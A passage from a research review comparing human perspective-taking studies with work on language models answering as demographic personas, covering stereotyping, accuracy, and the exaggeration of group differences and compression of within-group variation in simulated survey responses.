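The effect may also depend on whether a person asks "how would I feel in his place?" or "how does he feel?" Galinsky and Moskowitz cite a 1996 experiment in which both kinds of imagining produced self-other overlap. *The Motivations of Social Tuning*, a student project by Perez, Vega and Beatty, cites later work by Myers, Laurent and Hodges (2014) in which people were more likely to show overlap when they imagined the situation through their own eyes than through the other person's. If the later result is right, the reduction in stereotyping depends partly on people thinking about themselves. An instruction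 to think strictly as the other person would then reduce stereotyping less, although it sounds more faithful to that person.

### Judging someone and acting like them

All of these experiments measured what people said about someone else. A persona prompt usually tells a model to answer as a woman or a Republican, not to give its opinion of women or Republicans, so the closer comparison is with how people behave after imagining that they are someone else.

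Imagining another person's viewpoint can make people behave more stereotypically themselves. *Perspective takers behave more stereotypically* (Galinsky, Wang and Ku, 2008) reports nine studies of this effect. Perspective-takers rated the other person's stereotypical traits, good and bad, as more descriptive of themselves. They did better on an analytic task after taking a professor's perspective and worse after taking a cheerleader's. Those who had imagined an elderly person's viewpoint competed less than those who had imagined an African American's. The extent to which people had absorbed the stereotype into their self-image helped explain their behavior, but how much they liked the person did not.

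These findings fit a theory that Galinsky, Ku and Wang published in 2005. They argue that perspective-taking helps people get along with others, and that people use any information they have, including stereotypes, to coordinate their behavior with someone. Perspective-taking can therefore create self-other overlap in two ways. When people judge someone, they attribute some of their own traits to that person, which weakens the stereotype. When they act, they adopt traits that the stereotype leads them to believe the person has.

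Follow-up experiments measured both people's own behavior and their judgments of others. People who had imagined an old man's life later walked more slowly and became more conservative, but they were less inclined to see others as dependent. After writing about an African American, people with a stronger tendency to take others' perspectives behaved more aggressively but were less likely to judge others as aggressive. The same pattern appeared among Americans and Singaporeans. The Singaporean evidence on judgments is weaker than it looks because, as Wang and colleagues point out, participants there judged a woman of unknown age rather than someone they knew to be elderly.

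The walking result warrants even more caution. It resembles a famous claim by the psychologist John Bargh that exposing people to words about old age makes them walk more slowly, an effect known as elderly priming. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that by 2012, researchers had published 12 studies of the effect in eight articles, but together the studies were compatible with effect sizes from −0.1 to +1.0, where 0 means no effect. Independent teams that registered their plans in advance have since run large studies and failed to reproduce the effect.

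Imagining a man's whole day demands more than reading a few words, so these failures don't directly refute the perspective-taking studies, but they do make the slower-walking result hard to rely on. The professor and cheerleader results deserve some of the same doubt, since they also depend on a brief exercise changing how people perform afterwards. People's ratings of their own traits may be safer evidence, because they don't require such a large step from thought to action.

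Even if all these results held up, the parallel with persona prompts would be imperfect. The participants' behavior carried over from an earlier exercise, and nobody told them to act like a professor or an old man, whereas a persona prompt is an explicit instruction to play a role.

### Answering as someone of another race

In *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) asked Black and White crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay, to answer a set of written prompts twice. They answered once as themselves and once as someone of the other race and the same gender. They received a label and some questions but no photograph or life story of the person they were portraying, which put them in nearly the same position as a model with a persona prompt.

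The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the real answers from the portrayed ones and examined which words and usage patterns distinguished them. Some of the most predictive features were known racial stereotypes. White participants also seemed to generalize and stereotype more than Black participants did. This may be because Black Americans, as a minority, see more of White people's lives than White people see of theirs, but the experiment did not test that.

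The result shows that stereotypes helped to distinguish the portrayals, but not that most portrayals were stereotypical. A feature can distinguish a set of answers even if only a minority of them have it, just as old age distinguishes Florida's population even though most Floridians are not old.

The design may also have encouraged exaggeration. Crowdworkers answered a question as themselves and then as a person of another race, so giving the same answer twice could feel like failing the task and look like not trying. Yet many real people of the two races would answer an everyday question in much the same way.

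Kambhatla and colleagues found that people use stereotypes when they have to produce another group's answers from a label, even though in Galinsky and Moskowitz's experiments taking an individual's perspective made people's descriptions less stereotyped. Kambhatla's team did not compare portrayal with another way of thinking about the group, such as describing it from the outside, so their results can't show that portraying someone creates or strengthens stereotypes.

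### What decides the direction, and how firm is the evidence?

The effect seems to depend mostly on what people draw on when they imagine someone else's viewpoint. If that person is an ordinary individual, or belongs to a group about which nobody has preconceptions, people can draw on their self-image, and stereotyping falls. If the person looks like the stereotype, or people have recently been reminded of it, they draw on the stereotype instead, and stereotyping rises. The effect also depends on the type of response, because people's judgments of others can become less stereotyped while their own behavior becomes more stereotyped.

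A third influence is the relationship between the groups. Wang and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which people strongly committed to their own group judged another group less favorably after taking its perspective. *Do You See What I See?* (2024), a doctoral thesis by Eliana Buonaiuto, likewise concludes that a person's motivation and the existing relationship between the groups affect whether perspective-taking reduces hostility.

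Among these conditions, the reduction in stereotyping has the most support. Wang and colleagues list replications by several teams with a number of different groups, and related findings have continued to appear. Todd, Galinsky and Bodenhausen (2012), in *Perspective-taking undermines stereotype maintenance processes*, found that perspective-taking weakens some of the habits of thought that keep stereotypes in place. Hutchings, Simpson and colleagues (2021) found, as their title says, that *Perspective taking reduces intergroup bias in visual representations of faces*.

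The size of the reduction is much less certain. Galinsky and Moskowitz's first experiment had about 12 students per condition, and their third had 10. With groups that small, a simple comparison between two conditions has a good chance of reaching significance only if the true difference is more than a standard deviation, so published results from small experiments tend to overstate effects.

Field experiments suggest more modest effects. *What reduces prejudice in the real world?* is a meta-analysis of programs tested in community settings since 2009. Across 34 programs or versions of programs, with 7,522 participants, attitudes toward minority groups improved by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. Perspective-taking may have worked better than contact between groups, though it was one of the less studied approaches. A laboratory experiment comparing two conditions would need about 115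 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.37.

That meta-analysis measured attitudes, and a change in attitudes is not evidence of a change in stereotypes. Buonaiuto began a larger meta-analysis, *When will people take the perspective of other group members?*, covering 91 papers and 28,917 participants, because perspective-taking does not always reduce negative attitudes and sometimes increases hostility.

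The benefit may also not extend to the group. Galinsky and Moskowitz found that imagining one old man changed students' ratings of the elderly in general. *Reducing automatic intergroup bias through perspective taking?* (2023) measured people's automatic responses and found that the effects on individuals did not generalize to the ethnic group. The studies used different groups and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a preference model steered with a group label has to represent the group, so a change in how people see one member would not be enough.

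The evidence for an increase in stereotyping is thinner. Skorinko and Sinclair's experiments form a coherent series, and the priming experiment supports their explanation well, but they all come from one team and cover only elderly and overweight people. The behavioral results come largely from another team and partly depend on a kind of effect that has replicated poorly. Kambhatla and colleagues' portrayals are the closest match to persona prompting, but they come from a single dataset about two races, with no comparison condition to show how much of the stereotyping came from the portrayal itself.

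## Does imagining another person's viewpoint make people more accurate about it?

Imagining another person's viewpoint does not seem to make people better at knowing what that person thinks or feels, and it may make them slightly worse. People do become more accurate when they learn something new, for example by asking. Most of the evidence comes from the 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018). The paper calls learning someone's view directly "perspective-getting".

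Their results go against common sense. They described some of the tests to 336 online workers and asked who would do better, people told to imagine the other person's viewpoint or people given no special instructions. About 68% chose the perspective-takers, and only 16% expected no difference.

### Less bias is not the same as more accuracy

People tend to assume that others see things as they do, a bias psychologists call egocentrism. Perspective-taking often reduces this bias, and this reduction is easy to mistake for better understanding. Suppose a man rates bowling 6 out of 7 and guesses that his wife would also rate it 6. After imagining her point of view, he lowers his guess to 5, though he has learned nothing new about her. If her real rating is 3, his error falls from 3 points to 2, but if it is 6, his error rises from 0 to 1.

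Earlier research mostly covered situations in which the two sides were known to disagree, such as buyers and sellers, opposing negotiators, or Republicans and Democrats. There, almost any move away from one's own view is a move toward the other person's. Eyal and colleagues compare this to predicting the flips of a two-headed coin, where people who tend to guess tails will improve if they guess tails less often, whatever their reason. A fair test has to include questions on which people agree as well as ones on which they differ, and measure whether perspective-takers can tell which is which. On some questions, egocentrism is the better strategy. In a 1987 experiment they cite, married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own.

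The same problem affects research on stereotypes. Beliefs about age are among the most accurate stereotypes that psychologists have studied, so when Galinsky and Moskowitz's students stereotyped the elderly less, they may have become less accurate about them.

One of the tasks shows how a drop in egocentrism can be mistaken for insight. Participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister then moves the violin to a red container and rearranges the room. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Since they knew where the violin was and Vicki did not, a high estimate for the red container indicated egocentrism. In all four experiments that used the task, perspective-takers gave the red container a lower estimate than the control group did, in one case 28% instead of 39%. Because a less egocentric answer on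 this task is necessarily more accurate, Eyal and colleagues excluded the task from their analysis of accuracy.

### What happened in the 25 experiments

The first 15 experiments used standard tests of how well people read strangers. Participants named the emotion in photographs of faces or body postures, chose the word that best described the look in someone's eyes, separated real smiles from fake ones, or judged whether people on video were lying. Half of the participants in the main comparison received the usual instruction to imagine being the person they were looking at. The table gives the average number of correct answers in some of these experiments.

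| Test | Items | No special instruction | Imagine being the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (largest of eight experiments) | 24 | 19.8 | 19.1 |
| Emotions in body postures | 24 | 16.5 | 15.9 |
| Thoughts and feelings from the eyes | 36 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| Real and fake smiles | 20 | 13.7 | 12.2 |
| Real and fake smiles, repeated | 20 | 12.4 | 14.1 |
| True and false statements | 10 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

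The perspective-takers scored lower on average in all eight experiments with faces, though usually only slightly. The smile test gave one significant result in each direction, so neither deserves much weight alone. In the lie test, both groups did about as well as chance.

These tests give people very little information about the other person, sometimes only a photograph of a stranger's eyes. The next nine experiments therefore used people who knew something about each other. Couples predicted each other's opinions and favorite activities. Strangers talked briefly and then predicted each other's taste in movies, jokes, videos or art, and business students predicted each other's views after acting out a performance review. Perspective-takers' predictions were again a little further from the real answers than other participants' predictions. The two groups did not differ significantly on two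 other measures of accuracy, the correlation between predicted and real answers and the number of exactly correct predictions.

The movie and joke experiments are the most relevant to group labels because they used posters and jokes aimed at either men or women. Someone who had just met their partner could therefore rely on gender stereotypes. Imagining the partner's viewpoint raised the average error from 1.03 to 1.20 points for movies and from 1.24 to 1.46 for jokes, both on five-point scales. A third experiment, with humorous dating advice, found a smaller increase that was not significant. Greater reliance on stereotypes could explain these results, but the size of the errors doesn't show whether people's predictions moved toward the stereotypes.

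Across all 25 experiments, perspective-taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.32. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen perspective-taker would be more accurate than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 44% of the time, instead of 50%. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because some participants contribute more than one comparison (the 101 business students contribute four). The evidence that perspective-taking has no general benefit is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces accuracy.

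In the first 15 experiments, perspective-takers said they had tried harder to adopt the other person's viewpoint, and they took longer to answer, so they did not simply ignore the instruction. Eyal and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the poor results. Telling people to think hard did not reduce accuracy, so overthinking is an unlikely explanation. Telling them to trust their intuition made them less accurate, and telling them to copy the smiles they saw had no clear effect. Even people told to assume that their partner saw things exactly as they did were not significantly less accurate than the control group. The remaining explanation is that people who shift perspective consult different information, but that information is not reliably better.

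Perspective-taking did not reliably make people more confident either, although it occasionally did, according to the paper's abstract. Confidence fell in the first 15 experiments and rose slightly, but not significantly, in the next nine. Across all the experiments that measured confidence, it fell slightly, with borderline significance.

### Asking the other person

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In 104 couples, together for 10 years on average, one partner predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I like to pay cash whenever possible", on a seven-point scale. A control group used any strategy they liked. The perspective-takers spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life, seen through the partner's eyes, almost the same exercise that Galinsky and Moskowitz used. Three other groups spent the five minutes asking their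 partners about the statements. One group asked about all of them, one about only the even-numbered ones and one about only the odd-numbered ones. Partners gave their opinions in conversation, not as numbers, so the predictors still had to estimate each rating.

| | Control | Imagined partner's day | Asked about half | Asked about all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (points) | 1.46 | 1.71 | 1.15–1.21 | 0.88 |
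| Correlation with real answers | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.81 |
| Exactly right, out of 20 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 6.4–7.4 | 8.6 |
| Believed they got right | 12.6 | 13.5 | 13.5–14.5 | 14.8 |

Asking about everything cut the average error by 40% compared with the control group. Perspective-taking increased it by 17%, even though the participants had years of knowledge to draw on.

The people who asked about half the statements became more accurate on that half but did no better than the control group on the rest. This is partly because the researchers chose statements on which people's answers are unrelated. For example, knowing whether someone likes to pay cash doesn't help predict their view of the police. With related statements, some of the benefit should carry over.

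People who had asked about every statement got more than twice as many exactly right as the perspective-takers did, which is unsurprising because they had heard the answers. But they believed they had got only about one more right, as the bottom row of the table shows. Confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 did not differ significantly between the groups, and people's confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. People who imagine another person's view therefore have little way of telling that the result is poor.

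### Being in the other person's situation

People can also get someone's perspective by going through the same experience. In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) asked people to estimate how a stranger had felt about each of 50 pictures, either by watching the stranger's face or by looking at the pictures themselves. Across five experiments, those who saw the pictures were substantially more accurate. But people thought they had done better from faces than they had, because they overestimated how much expressions reveal and how much people's reactions to the same picture differ.

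This result narrows down what goes wrong in perspective-taking. People can use their own reactions to judge someone else's accurately, provided they are reacting to what the other person actually saw. In the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, participants also had to imagine the situation, and any mistake there would have carried over into their answers. A model given only a group label also has to fill in the situation.

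Sharing someone's experience works only if both people react to it alike, and a brief simulation may differ from the real thing in important ways. Eyal and colleagues give the example of a sighted person walking around a room blindfolded to learn what lifelong blindness is like. Asking can also fail, since people may lie or may not know what they think. In a later review, *Through a looking glass, darkly*, Epley and Eyal (2019) still conclude that getting someone's perspective directly is the most widely effective method, while perspective-taking is likely to help only in very specific circumstances.

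### When a stereotype gives the right answer

People don't have to ignore a person's group to be accurate about them. *Reading Between the Minds* (Lewis, Hodges and colleagues, 2012) found that people guessed a stranger's thoughts more accurately when their guesses followed a stereotype. The study used videotaped interviews with 14 women who had recently had their first child. Each woman had watched her own interview and reported what she had been thinking at particular moments. The researchers then showed the tapes to 161 students, stopping at those moments to ask what the woman had been thinking.

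Coders scored each guess from 0 for entirely wrong to 100 for essentially the same as the mother's real thought. Other coders rated how typical of new mothers each guess and each real thought was. When a mother's real thought was fairly typical, the predicted score was about 35 for a stereotypical guess and 18 for an unusual one. When her thought was less typical, the gap shrank to 25 versus 21. The students' average score was only 24, and it was still about 17 when the researchers paired their guesses with thoughts from a different mother. Much of the students' accuracy therefore came from knowing what new mothers tend to think, and rather little came from reading the particular woman on the screen.

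Lewis and colleagues did not tell anyone to use stereotypes, so they measured a correlation, not the effect of a strategy. They also studied perceptions of new mothers, whose stereotype (tired but happy) is fairly accurate and mostly friendly. They expected inaccurate stereotypes to make people less accurate, but the evidence for that is mixed so far. Hodges and Kezer (2021) did not expect stereotypes to help people guess the thoughts of Middle Eastern people, but more stereotypical guesses were again more accurate. They suggest this may be because participants' stereotypes were less negative than they had anticipated. Guesses that stayed close to what the speaker was saying aloud were also more accurate.

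These findings are compatible with perspective-taking failing to make people more accurate. People in a control group already know the stereotypes and can use them without being told to imagine anything. If perspective-taking makes people rely less on a stereotype that is true, it could even reduce their accuracy.

They also show how caricature can pass a test of accuracy. A student who guessed the most typical thought for every mother would score fairly well, but the guesses would describe 14 women who all think alike. One mother said she felt sad, as if the person she had been before the baby was lost. Coders rated this thought as untypical, so that student would miss it.

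Imagining the other side's view can make people less accurate when they start from a false belief. In *Be Mindwise*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Epley describes a negotiation experiment on overfishing. Four people, each representing a different fishing group, discussed how to share a limited stock of cod and then said how much they would catch. Some first considered what each of the others would think was fair. These perspective-takers expected the others to be more selfish than they were, took more fish and exhausted the stock fastest. Epley argues that stereotypes exaggerate the differences between opposing groups, and that thinking hard about the other side's view increases the exaggeration. The result depends partly on the choice of a conflict, where people were already likely to distrust each other too much. Studies that choose topics on which two sides disagree have the opposite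 problem, because perspective-taking is bound to look good in them.

### When do people use themselves and when a stereotype?

Accuracy depends partly on whether people guess from their own opinions (which psychologists call projection) or from a stereotype. Projection makes another group look too much like one's own, while a stereotype can make it look too different.

In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed that people project their own views onto someone who seems similar to them, and rely on a stereotype of the person's group when the person seems different. On this view, a young Democrat would guess another young Democrat's opinion of a new tax from their own opinion, but would guess an elderly Republican's from what they believe about elderly people or Republicans. People would then depend on stereotypes most for the groups they know least about. Ames found support for this rule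 in a series of studies, but Ishii and Takezawa (2017), in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, found evidence against it in all four of their replications. Their participants projected regardless of how similar the other person seemed.

Later work by Ames, Mor and Toma complicates the rule. They found that people encouraged to look for ways someone differed from a group stereotyped less and projected more, while people encouraged to look for ways someone differed from themselves did the opposite. People in the first case see an individual who departs from the group, whereas those in the second need a basis other than themselves for a guess. It is therefore hard to predict from similarity alone whether someone will imagine a group as too much like themselves or as a caricature.

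### Predicting a whole group

All the experiments by Eyal and colleagues measured accuracy about individuals, whereas a preference model steered with a group label has to predict how answers are distributed across many people. In the movie, joke and video experiments, participants also predicted the reactions of an average man and an average woman, which is closer to a preference model's task, but the pooled results cover only predictions about their partner. Even if people could predict a group's average reaction accurately, they might still be unable to imagine how much its members disagree.

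Epley describes one real case involving a whole group. In 2010, when the US government was considering whether to let gay and lesbian soldiers serve openly, 1,167 retired officers signed an open letter opposing the change and predicting serious damage to morale and cohesion. The Pentagon instead surveyed 115,052 soldiers, of whom 70% expected the effect to be neutral or positive. A study one year after the change described it as a "non-event". The survey clearly predicted the outcome better than the letter did, but the case is weak evidence about imagination, because the officers chose to sign a political letter and those who expected no trouble had no reason to sign.

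The control group in these experiments also differs from a preference model without a persona. People in the control group were already trying to predict someone else's answers, so they could use everything they knew about that person. Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that perspective-taking might help someone who would otherwise not think about the other person at all, such as a politician who drafts a policy without considering what citizens want. An unsteered model judge may be in a similar position, since its prompt doesn't mention the group. A persona prompt could then improve its answers by bringing in knowledge the model already has, even though imagining the other person's viewpoint adds nothing for people who are already trying to predict. A closer equivalent of the human experiments would compare a prompt that tells a model to answer as a person over 65 with one that asks it to predict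 how people over 65 would answer.

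## Do language models overstate how far groups differ?

Language models often overstate the differences between groups when they answer survey questions as members of those groups. The evidence is clearest for political groups. For other traits, such as income or role at work, the differences they produce can be close to the real ones. Most of the models also show too little disagreement among people who share a description.

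### An early hope and an early doubt

Much of the interest in simulated survey respondents goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2022), by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. They gave GPT-3 first-person backstories describing people's demographic traits and had it answer survey questions as those people, a method they named "silicon sampling". They argued that the model contained many different biases, so the right backstory could bring out the attitudes of a particular group. They called a model's ability to do this "algorithmic fidelity" and reported strong evidence of it for US politics.

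Santurkar and colleagues turned the Pew polls into a test called OpinionQA. They measured how each model answered without a persona, then steered the models toward particular groups. Without a persona, the models' answers resembled those of some groups much more than others, and this mismatch persisted after steering. The result doesn't show whether models exaggerate group differences, because a poor match could mean that a persona moves the answers too little, too far or in the wrong direction.

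Later research partly supports both views. According to the review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), models can approximate some populations' overall answers while distorting the relationships between variables. In one study it covers, average answers were fairly close to the real ones, but 48% of the regression coefficients estimated from generated data differed significantly from those estimated from human data.

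### How much does a description reveal about someone's answers?

Even a perfect model can learn only what a persona prompt contains, which for many judgments is very little. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Using regression to separate the influence of the raters' traits from that of the text, they found that the traits, mostly demographic, accounted for between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings. Differences between the texts accounted for far more, over 70% in one dataset.

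Raters' traits explained 2.9% of the variation in how offensive they found Reddit comments. Someone who already knew how people in general rate each comment could reduce their typical prediction error by only about 2% by also learning the rater's traits.

By contrast, people's traits explained 72% of the variation in how they voted in the 2012 US presidential election. The difference is due to the data as well as the topic, because the voting data also included people's attitudes and behavior, which most of the rating datasets lacked.

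Persona prompts followed the same pattern. Hu and Collier gave models the traits of 600 participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and had them predict the participants' answers to 21 questions. The models were more accurate when a regression on the traits explained more of the variation in answers, and one of the best models explained about 81% as much variation as the regression did. When the traits explained less than 10% of the variation, the models' predictions often explained none. Success at simulating voters is therefore poor evidence that a model can simulate people's ratings of text, which is closer to what a preference model does.

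Their results also show that adding a persona can improve predictions for reasons other than the traits it describes. In one toxicity dataset, the predictions of the base model Llama 2 70B explained 17% of the variation in ratings without a persona and 40% with one. The raters' traits could account for only about 3% of the variation, so most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps because the longer prompt made the task clearer. GPT-4's predictions on the same dataset got slightly worse with a persona.

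### Where do Democrats and Republicans stand?

Jeoung and colleagues tested for exaggeration by asking six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten political questions from the ANES. They compared the answers with party supporters' own positions and with survey participants' guesses about where the two parties stood. The table shows the results for two of the models. Its middle columns cover a health insurance question, where 1 means a government plan and 7 means private insurance. The last column averages the gaps on the nine questions that used a seven-point scale.

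| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | Average gap, nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' own positions | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Human guesses | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

People overstated the average gap between the two parties' supporters by about a third. Llama 2 nearly doubled it, and GPT-3.5 more than tripled it. There were exceptions. Llama 2, for example, gave both parties the same position on the rights of people accused of crimes, although their supporters differed by about half a point.

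Jeoung and colleagues summarize the exaggeration with $g$, the measure from Bordalo and colleagues' theory. It averaged 0.44 for the human guesses and ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 at 0.89. The question on women's rights distorts these averages because supporters of the two parties differed by only 0.27 points, which gave the human guesses a $g$ of 3.26. Without that question, the human average falls to about 0.13, while GPT-3.5's stays above 1.5. Exaggeration was weaker on a questionnaire about moral values, where $g$ ranged from −0.33 to 0.90, though there were no human guesses for comparison.

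Some of the apparent exaggeration may come from the study's design. As in some of Bordalo and colleagues' comparisons, supporters reported their own positions, but the estimates were of the parties' positions. The human answers also cover several decades, while a model may be describing the parties as they are now. Comparing the models with human guessers, who placed the same parties, addresses the mismatch between supporters and parties but not the difference in time period. The models also described each party from the outside and did not answer as one of its supporters.

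### Does warning the model help?

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three prompts meant to reduce exaggeration. The first began with a warning that people tend to overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are. The second showed the model its first answer with the same warning and asked for a revised answer. The third asked for reasons.

They judged these prompts by a different measure, κ. To calculate it, they take the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats in the model's output, divide how often the model gives that answer for Republicans by how often it does so for Democrats, and then divide the result by the share of real Republicans who chose it. On the political questions, GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to 27 with the warning, 25 with the revision and 33 with the request for reasons. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro also improved. The other two models started at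 about 11, already below the 18 for real supporters' answers, so they had less room to improve.

These figures are weak evidence that the prompts work. κ depends little on how far apart a model places the parties. A model that always answers 5 for Republicans and 3 for Democrats gets the same frequency ratio as one that always answers 7 and 1.

Some of the drop in κ when models were asked for reasons may come from collecting fewer answers. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added one to every count. If a model gives one answer for Republicans in all 20 runs and never gives it for Democrats, the ratio is 21 to 1. With only five runs it is 6 to 1, which is smaller by a factor of 3.5 even though the model has behaved identically. In 11 of the 20 results for GPT-4 and Llama 2, asking for reasons lowered κ by a factor of almost exactly 3.5, as would happen if the answers had not changed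 but the researchers had collected fewer of them. A more convincing test would compare the gap between the parties before and after each prompt, using the same number of answers.

### Two surveys and four models

The study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng is closer to persona steering, because the models predicted the answers of people with particular traits. It used ten questions from the General Social Survey, which measures American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. For each question, the researchers put the traits of about 100 real respondents into prompts and had four models predict their answers. The American profiles listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party.

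The first test was whether the models could predict individuals' answers better than simple statistical methods could. One method was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar traits, based on a separate half of the survey data. On the American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time and a regression 62%, while the best model only tied with the lookup table. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table was right about 39% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% for models that had to give a single answer. Anyone who already has such data should therefore use it instead of a persona, but the results don't show that the models have no information about groups, because the lookup table drew on real survey answers and the models didn't.

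The models also greatly overstated how closely people's traits relate to their opinions. The table shows Chen and colleagues' example about confidence in banks alongside two others.

| Question | Compared by | Real people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in banks | Political views | 1.5% of variation | Up to 67% |
| Whether men should work and women stay at home | Political views | About 10% of variation | 60–69% |
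| Who should provide for people, the government or themselves | Education | Gap under 5 points | Gap of 74 points |

The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, but someone who relied on the models would conclude that the country is deeply divided over banks.

To see how such errors could affect a business or a government, the researchers compared the share of each group at the high end of the answer scale. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Across all four models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the real gap. Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of comparisons on the American survey and 72% on the World Values Survey.

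The larger model in each pair scored higher on the stereotyping index, which is the models' excess in explained variation. Sonnet scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 in both surveys, and Llama 70B scored higher than Llama 8B wherever both gave usable answers. Companies have since released much stronger models than these four, so the comparison can't rule out later improvement.

### Could the small samples explain the result?

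Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from thousands of people but the models' figures from about 100 simulated respondents per question. This difference matters because small samples make groups look more different than they are. Even if group membership had no effect on the answers, the share of variation it appeared to explain would average

$$\frac{\text{number of groups} - 1}{\text{number of respondents} - 1}$$

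With seven political categories and 100 respondents, this is $6/99$, or about 6%. The typical stereotyping index on the American survey was 3 to 10 percentage points, so sample size could account for much of the index.

The comparison between countries is much less reliable. The World Values Survey sample had about 91 respondents per question. If they came from all 63 countries, each country's average would rest on only one or two simulated people, and differences between countries would account for about 69% of the variance by chance alone.

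The gaps have the same weakness. If 100 respondents were divided equally among seven groups, each group would have about 14. Even if half of every group's population gave a high answer, the highest and lowest groups in the sample would typically differ by about 36 percentage points. Some of the inflated gaps and wrong choices of group may therefore be noise. Chen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the simulated respondents, but this can't remove the bias, because every resample comes from the same small set. A fairer comparison would use equally small samples of real people.

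The most extreme results hold despite this objection. Adjusting for sample size lowers the 67% for banks only to about 65%. The 74-point gap between education levels has a confidence interval of 60 to 86 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Asking a model for a single answer can also exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives support a policy. A model with accurate figures for both groups that gives its best guess for each person will answer "yes" for every liberal and "no" for every conservative, which turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by also asking for percentages. The stereotyping index remained positive, so the single-answer format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

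### Can a model exaggerate and flatten at once?

The largest gaps Chen and colleagues found suggest that the models exaggerated the differences between American political groups. Their stereotyping index can't show whether the models also failed to reproduce the disagreement within each group.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured the two errors separately. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared each one's answers to 15 questions with the real person's. Every profile contained 31 details, including country, age, health and 21 statements about personal values. The human and simulated samples were the same size, and the researchers fitted their predictions on one set of people and tested them on another, which avoids the bias in Chen and colleagues'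 comparison.

In the table, the total variation in real people's answers equals 1.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation predictable from the profile | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Remaining variation | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

In both GPT-5-mini and Gemini, the profile produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in answers as it did among real people, while answers for people with similar profiles varied less than a third as much as those people's own answers. The profile accounted for 73% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 70% in Gemini's. By that measure GPT-5-mini seems to caricature people slightly more, although Gemini exaggerated the effect of the profile more.

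Asking the same model again restores little of the missing disagreement. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times, and the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that their profiles don't explain.

The profiles contained much more than a group label, which affects what the result means for demographic stereotypes. Personal values accounted for about 70% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with about a third in people's. That leaves roughly 0.14 for country, age, gender and other circumstances combined, compared with about 0.13 for real people. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to have mainly exaggerated how much people's stated values determine their opinions, and to have exaggerated demographic differences only a little overall. For Gemini, values accounted for more than half, so the other details could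 have had up to about twice their real influence.

### Income and life satisfaction

A study of well-being had more favorable results. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and had them predict each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. Each profile contained around 40 details, including which of ten income groups the person placed their household in.

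| | Real people | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in satisfaction per income group | 0.22 points | 0.24–0.28 points |
| Average standard deviation within an income group | 2.17 points | 0.86–1.64 points |
| Increase per income group, in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.15–0.30 |

The models exaggerated the effect of income by 10% to 31%, far less than the two- to fourfold gaps in Chen and colleagues' study. But the spread of answers within income groups was 24% to 60% smaller in the models than in real life, which could mislead. Relative to the spread, as the bottom row shows, income appears to matter up to three times as much in the models as in real life, mostly because the spread is smaller.

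The models also largely preserved the pattern of disagreement within groups. Poorer people's satisfaction varies more than richer people's, and all six models reproduced this. In the human data, the standard deviation in the lowest income group was about 45% above the average for all groups. In Claude Sonnet 5's predictions, it was 58% above Claude's average, which was much lower than the human one. In the highest income group, however, the human standard deviation was about average, while Claude's was 22% above its average. Powdthavee tested whether the full human and model patterns were identical and rejected this for all six models.

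The loss of spread may have little to do with language models. The instructions asked for the answer each person would "most likely" give, and any method that makes one best guess per person will miss some individual variation. Two ordinary regressions trained on the real survey answers also understated the spread while keeping much of its pattern across income groups.

### For which topics is exaggeration best established?

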